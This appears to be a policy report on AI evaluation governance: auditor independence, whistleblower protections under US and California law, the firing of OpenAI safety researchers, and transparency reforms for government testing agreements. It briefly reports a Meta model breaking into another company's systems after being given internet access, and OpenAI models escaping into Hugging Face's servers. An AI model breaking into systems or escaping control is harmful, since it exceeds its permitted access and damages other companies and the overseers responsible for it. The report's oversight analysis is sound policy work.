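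Auditors also need independence from the companies that pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies now produce the evaluations themselves or choose who does. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The draft Great American AI Act would instead require frontier developers to hire government-licensed auditors, though the developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

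Independent auditors can make mistakes, so someone has to check their security as well. Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured its test of a Meta model and gave the model internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems.

### Whistleblowers

Staff may be the only people who see an agency or developer break a promise, but they also sign confidentiality agreements. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

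#### The notice in federal nondisclosure agreements

Section 2302(b)(13) of Title 5 of the US Code bars agencies from implementing or enforcing a nondisclosure agreement with their employees unless it contains a prescribed statement. The statement confirms that the agreement doesn't override existing rights to communicate with Congress or to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. These reports can cover lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

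A CAISI tester who learned that a colleague had kept a copy of a model's weights after the deletion date could report this to the Commerce Department's inspector general, even if the nondisclosure agreement listed no such exception. Rules on classified information would still apply, so a report containing any would have to go to someone with clearance. This part of the law excludes NSA staff, who have separate protections for reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

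British law also prevents a contract from blocking a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. But that protection doesn't cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, which limits what AISI staff can reveal about material covered by the Official Secrets Act.

#### Immunity for reporting a trade secret

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 protects people inside companies as well as government staff. It gives immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a US federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

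If an employer's contract with an employee, contractor or consultant governs confidential information, the employer must mention the immunity in it or refer to a policy that explains the immunity. An employer that does neither can still sue the person for theft of trade secrets, but can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that federal law allows for wilful theft.

The immunity has important gaps. A company can create a serious danger without breaking any law, and an employee who reported only the danger might not qualify. The section also doesn't forbid dismissal, and it mentions liability under trade secret law but not liability for breach of contract.

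California's SB 53 fills part of the first two gaps. It protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The table covers the case where such an employee has good evidence of both a serious danger and a violation of law, and reports them in confidence.

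| Who receives the report | Immunity under section 1833(b)? | Protection under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI | Yes | Probably, as a federal authority |
| AISI | No, because its officials aren't American | No |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Probably not | No |
| The employee's own lawyer | Yes | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

Section 1833(b) probably doesn't protect an employee who discloses information to METR. It does cover disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so the employee might argue that METR was meant to pass the information on, but that would be a risky defence to rely on when deciding whether to send a file.

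#### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its models' escape into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

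Both sides could be describing the same conduct, since a researcher may sincerely think an investigator needs a document that the company sincerely thinks goes beyond what it agreed to share. OpenAI hasn't said which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether its decision was fair. Even so, other employees may now avoid telling an evaluator anything that a manager hasn't approved. The three researchers said they feared this kind of effect on open disagreement within the company.

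Government evaluators could face the same problem. If CAISI investigated an incident, it would learn much more from engineers who could speak freely than from a file prepared by the company's lawyers. An evaluation agreement could name the employees who may answer questions without approval and list the few subjects that still require it. It could also bar the developer from punishing anyone for an honest answer within those limits. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, but it could still discipline someone who gave the evaluator another company's confidential data or sold a document to a rival.

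### Four possible reforms

The easiest reform would be for CAISI to publish the standard agreement it offers developers, as NIST already does for ordinary research contracts. Readers would learn which agencies may receive findings, whether those agencies may use a model for anything except testing, and when they must delete their copies. A small developer could see the terms before approaching the government. The main risk for CAISI is that a company could find it harder to get a special term that others would then demand. A template also wouldn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI had signed, so CAISI would need to list the subjects on which each agreement differs from it.

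A register would list every agreement with its parties, dates and legal form, and the agencies it covers. Officials have announced some of this information, but they can later remove it. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. A legal duty to keep the register would prevent that. The register shouldn't list individual tests until the model is public, because an entry for an unannounced model could reveal a planned launch. After the launch, there is little reason to hide that a government tested the model.

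Publishing test results after a delay would do the most to show whether the testing is any good. The evaluator would publish them after the launch and after the developer had fixed the serious flaws, subject to the developer's review for confidential details. The public could see what the testers looked for, what they found and whether the company acted on it. A published attack may still work on other models, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. To reduce that risk, the evaluator could leave out the method and report only the type of flaw.

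The length of the publication delay matters because models change quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July 2026, so a 90-day delay would have lasted until 7 October. AISI had tested GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, by the end of August. A developer could also postpone publication by postponing a fix. A better rule would set a deadline of perhaps 30 days after launch and require a written reason for each extension, which an inspector general could check.

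Redacted texts would show the actual promises in each agreement, including terms that one company negotiated for itself, so they would be the best way to find out whether the government treats companies equally. But officials may redact too much, as they did in the 132 pages that Marcus reviewed, and readers can sometimes work out a secret from the surrounding text. If the government had to describe and justify each redaction, as California requires of developers, readers could at least tell whether it hides a technical detail or a limit on what the NSA may do with a company's model.
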